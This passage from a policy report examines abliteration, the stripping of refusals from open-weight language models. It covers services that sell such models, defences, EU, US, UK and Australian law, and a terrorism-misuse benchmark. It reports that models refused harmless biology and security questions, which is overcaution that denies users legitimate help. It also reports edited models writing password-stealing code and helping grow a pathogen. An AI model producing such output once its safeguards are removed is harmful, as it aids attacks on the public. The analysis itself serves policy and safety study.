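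A defence like DDO is probably worth adding to a new model even if it lasts only weeks, because ordinary users lose so little. TAR's present drawbacks make it hard to justify. The danger is that a developer will treat such a safeguard as a reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals. The safeguard should count for very little in that decision, because it has to withstand the most skilled person who downloads the model. If that person removes it and shares the result, everyone else can download the altered copy.

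## Abliteration.ai and the legal duties of developers, modifiers and hubs

A very large model without refusals is of little use to someone who has no hardware to run it. Abliteration.ai, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, runs such models on its own service and charges for access. On 31 August 2026, three days after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, the company launched a version with the refusals edited out. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company advertised it on X for hacking, red teaming and testing AI agents, jobs that it said other models turn down. (Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.)

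### What the company blocks

A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. Customers can send in images. According to the company's reference page *LLM image moderation API*, dated May 2026, it forwards each one to a moderation service run by OpenAI, which checks for categories such as sexual content, violence and hate.

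The blocked list leaves out most of what worries security officials. According to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026), TechCrunch found in September that the service would write code to steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser and help grow a dangerous pathogen.

The company defends itself by arguing that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, its page for security testers, argues that a refusal halfway through an automated test disrupts the whole run, and that a provider can change its moderation without warning and break a tool that worked the day before. The page advertises 3 refusals in 100 harmful requests. Customers do want fewer unnecessary refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security.

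The company also denies that its service is uncontrolled. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, carries the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." and describes a layer between the customer's application and the model. The layer uses rules written by the customer to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request. In one example, it allows a request for attack code under a rule for authorised security work.

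This would help a bank that wants to limit what its own staff do with the model. It offers much less protection to anyone the customer might attack, because the customer decides what counts as authorised. It is also a paid add-on, according to the company's documentation, *Policy Gateway*, so a customer who wants no rules does not have to buy it.

NPR reported that the companies behind open-weight models don't know how people use them. Abliteration.ai is better placed to know, because every request passes through its machines, and it can also close accounts. But it doesn't store prompts or outputs by default. Security testers have good reason to want this policy, since their prompts may contain a client's secrets, but it also makes it harder to find out later who used the service for a crime.

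Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "alarming" that US companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation" and that American technology was helping people build and run such models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling jailbroken versions of other developers' models.

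Despite the criticism, the company added a cheaper model on 23 October. It was based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which had scored slightly above the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. The company said the new model was for "product owners and defenders". That week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites, and site owners were still patching them.

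### Venice.ai and the silence of the original developers

Venice.ai had already built a business partly on uncensored models. It sells access to 144 models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also commissioned the creator of the Dolphin models to make an uncensored version of Mistral-Small-24B. According to 10a Labs, the creator combined further training with a direct edit to the weights, and the resulting model reportedly refused 2.2 percent of requests. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used this model or Venice's service. Most of the project types it lists, such as chatbots and coding assistants, have ordinary uses, but at least one project was a clone of WormGPT, the chatbot once sold to criminals. Venice has also offered a smaller GLM model abliterated with Heretic.

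Neither Z.AI nor Mistral is known to have objected to these products, and their licences give them few grounds to do so. Mistral published Mistral-Small-24B under Apache 2.0. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 allows commercial use and requires a security review only from very large companies. A complaint would therefore have to rest on public law, which varies considerably by jurisdiction.

### The United States

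An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Under the framework, which followed in August, the biggest US developers give the government new models for a safety check before releasing them to the public. Wright reports that all open-source models are exempt, that the government has not published what the check involves, and that no other federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

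Ending the exemption would not have stopped Abliteration.ai, because the framework is voluntary, Z.AI is a Chinese company, and Abliteration.ai edits models that are already public. The government can still test a model after release, as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with GLM-5.3 in September, but by then people have the weights. According to *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026), technology executives at a White House summit on 29 September signed a document committing their companies to "self-police", which President Trump reportedly called "morally binding".

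California, where Abliteration.ai is based, has gone further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. However, it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most open-weight models have used fewer. It also doesn't require models to keep refusing requests after they have been edited.

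Ordinary criminal law still applies. A seller who knowingly helps a customer break into a computer can be guilty of a crime, regardless of the software involved. But it is hard to prove that a company knowingly helped if it advertises to defenders and does not store prompts.

### What the EU asks of the original developer

The EU's AI Act places duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. A developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

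Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, charging for the model ends the exemption, and so do licence restrictions that depend on the user's size. Z.AI might lose the exemption for GLM-5.3 because of its special condition for very large companies.

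The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

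The part of the Act most relevant to abliteration is a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, which lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. A developer that assessed a large open-weight model on the assumption that its refusals would hold would have trouble reconciling that with the recital. Under the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance, safeguards should likewise withstand attacks that use further training, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Mistral signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

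The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, three months before Arditi and colleagues published their paper, so these duties did not begin as a reaction to abliterated models.

The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a strong power over a hosted model, but it can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

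### When someone who edits a model becomes its provider

Somebody who modifies a model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, this applies only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

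Abliteration uses far less computation than that. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, which gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 2 × 10^24. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a model of this size at under $5, enough to rent one high-end graphics card for around two hours. The card can perform fewer than 10^19 operations in that time, so the edit would have to be about 200,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

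If the person making the change can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model used, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For models without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, more than 3,000 times what the $5 edit uses.

Under this test, people who publish abliterated models have no duties as providers, and Abliteration.ai has none for removing GLM-5.3's refusals. The original developer must consider such copies when it assesses a model with systemic risk, but nobody has to test the copies themselves.

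Measuring the computing used to modify a model is sensible because thousands of people adapt models for translation, medicine or customer service, and few of them could handle the paperwork of a model provider. Computing also gives a fair idea of how much new ability a modification adds, but it is a very poor guide to the protection removed. Wright reports that in Anthropic's tests, the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90 percent on three public measures of refusing dangerous requests. The abliterated version scored 3, 2 and 12 percent, with no significant loss of capability.

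The Commission could regulate such an edit without new legislation. Its test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing refusals from a highly capable model significantly changes the systemic risk, however little computing the edit needs. If it applied this reading only to models that already pose systemic risk, hobbyists who edit small models would be unaffected. A court might disagree, because people who modify models have had reason to expect otherwise from the guidelines. It would also be hard to fine a provider known only by a username.

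### What platform law asks of a hub

Under laws on online platforms, a hub's duties depend mostly on whether the content is illegal. An abliterated model usually isn't illegal, so these laws seldom require a hub to remove one, though they do give it duties about complaints and risk assessment.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for users' uploads as long as it doesn't know that they are illegal and acts quickly once it does. The service must let people report illegal content, but the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads. A hub that removes an upload must normally give the uploader its reasons. Larger platforms must also send those reasons, without personal details, to a public database. If that duty covers Hugging Face's removal of Audnai's model, outsiders could learn more from the database than the company was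 willing to tell Stokel-Walker.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that host users' content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act defines content broadly enough to include data files, so it could cover a model. But a hub has to remove the file only if having, using or sharing it is an offence. That would be hard to show for a general-purpose chat model.

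Uploaders may face more legal risk than hubs. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, anyone who supplies a program or data believing it is likely to be used for hacking commits an offence. A name such as "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber" might help a prosecutor prove that belief, but the uploader could reply that penetration testers use the same words.

Australia comes closest to having rules written for model hubs. An industry standard in force since December 2024 puts "model distribution platforms" in their own category and requires them to act against child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Hugging Face's current content policy is dated four months later, so its clause telling uploaders to minimise those two risks probably comes from the standard. In November 2025 the Australian regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had also tightened its terms of service, after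 eSafety warned it that Australians were misusing models from the site. Companies that don't comply with the standard face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

That is one of the few known cases of a regulator changing a hub's rules on models. The duty depends on what a model might generate and doesn't mention refusals, but removing refusals makes such material easier to produce. Hugging Face has nevertheless left thousands of abliterated models up.

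### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Some people outside government want legal duties that more directly address the removal of refusals from models. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, based its proposals on a July 2026 pilot test of 27 models, 23 open-weight and 4 closed. Two of the open-weight models were versions downloaded from mainstream hubs after other people had removed their safety training. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed.

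The testers asked each question once, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. They worded requests in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a question from a researcher. They then graded nearly 2,500 responses, comparing them with what a competent person could find through web searches in about the same time.

About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a search would provide. In 15 percent of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, which the testers called hedged compliance. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about planning an operation or avoiding detection.

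Whether a model was open or closed mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models complied almost every time, at rates of 89 and 100 percent. Each model gave about 90 responses on average, so the difference between those rates is about ten answers. The pilot included only four closed models and two stripped ones, too few to support broad conclusions about either group.

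Compliance was 17 percent when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. Tech Against Terrorism treats this gap as a structural weakness, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. But some people who say so are telling the truth, and the benchmark counts every answer to them as a failure, so its overall figures include some help that a reasonable developer might want its model to give.

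The organisation asks developers to test for terrorist misuse before release, using public standards written by specialists. It also wants anyone publishing the weights of a frontier model to first try to remove the model's refusals and report the outcome. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, it suggests a controlled release or none.

It says no major open-weight release is known to have a published test of this kind. That overlooks OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b with its refusals removed, though those were meant to measure the model's abilities, not how easily the refusals could be removed. Measuring abilities seems the better guide to a release decision, because developers should already assume that someone will remove the refusals.

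The organisation also wants duties for hosting platforms, model hubs and companies that run models for customers. It suggests that companies running models for customers check who is using models with their safeguards removed at scale. It also warned that someone could offer a frontier model without safeguards as a service from a permissive jurisdiction, and within weeks Abliteration.ai was selling such a service from California.

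### The case against new duties

Researchers who study refusal need models without it, and they share these models so that others can check their results. A large company can pay lawyers to handle a new legal duty, but a doctoral student might stop publishing. One team withheld its edited Gemma 2 models because of Google's use policy alone, and a law with fines would probably deter more people. It would deter uploaders who are anonymous or abroad the least.

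Models can also move to other hosts, as they did when Civitai banned models of real people. Abliterated models could go to Chinese hubs or torrents, where researchers would find them harder to study and victims would have nobody to complain to.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a broader case for open weights in a public letter in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban the use of Chinese open models in the United States. He argued that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced AI, and that safeguards improve when many people can examine a model. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Wright suspects that the dispute is at least as much about competition as about safety, and the companies on both sides do have money at stake.

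These objections are stronger against rules for files than against rules for a company that runs an abliterated model for paying strangers. Such a company already has its customers' account and payment details, and a genuine security firm could easily show who it is and what it has permission to test. The service could still move abroad, but it would need data centres and a way to take payments, which are much harder to relocate than a download. A duty to check customers would also leave researchers free to edit and share models for their own machines, but it would not stop someone from downloading a smaller abliterated model and running it at home.
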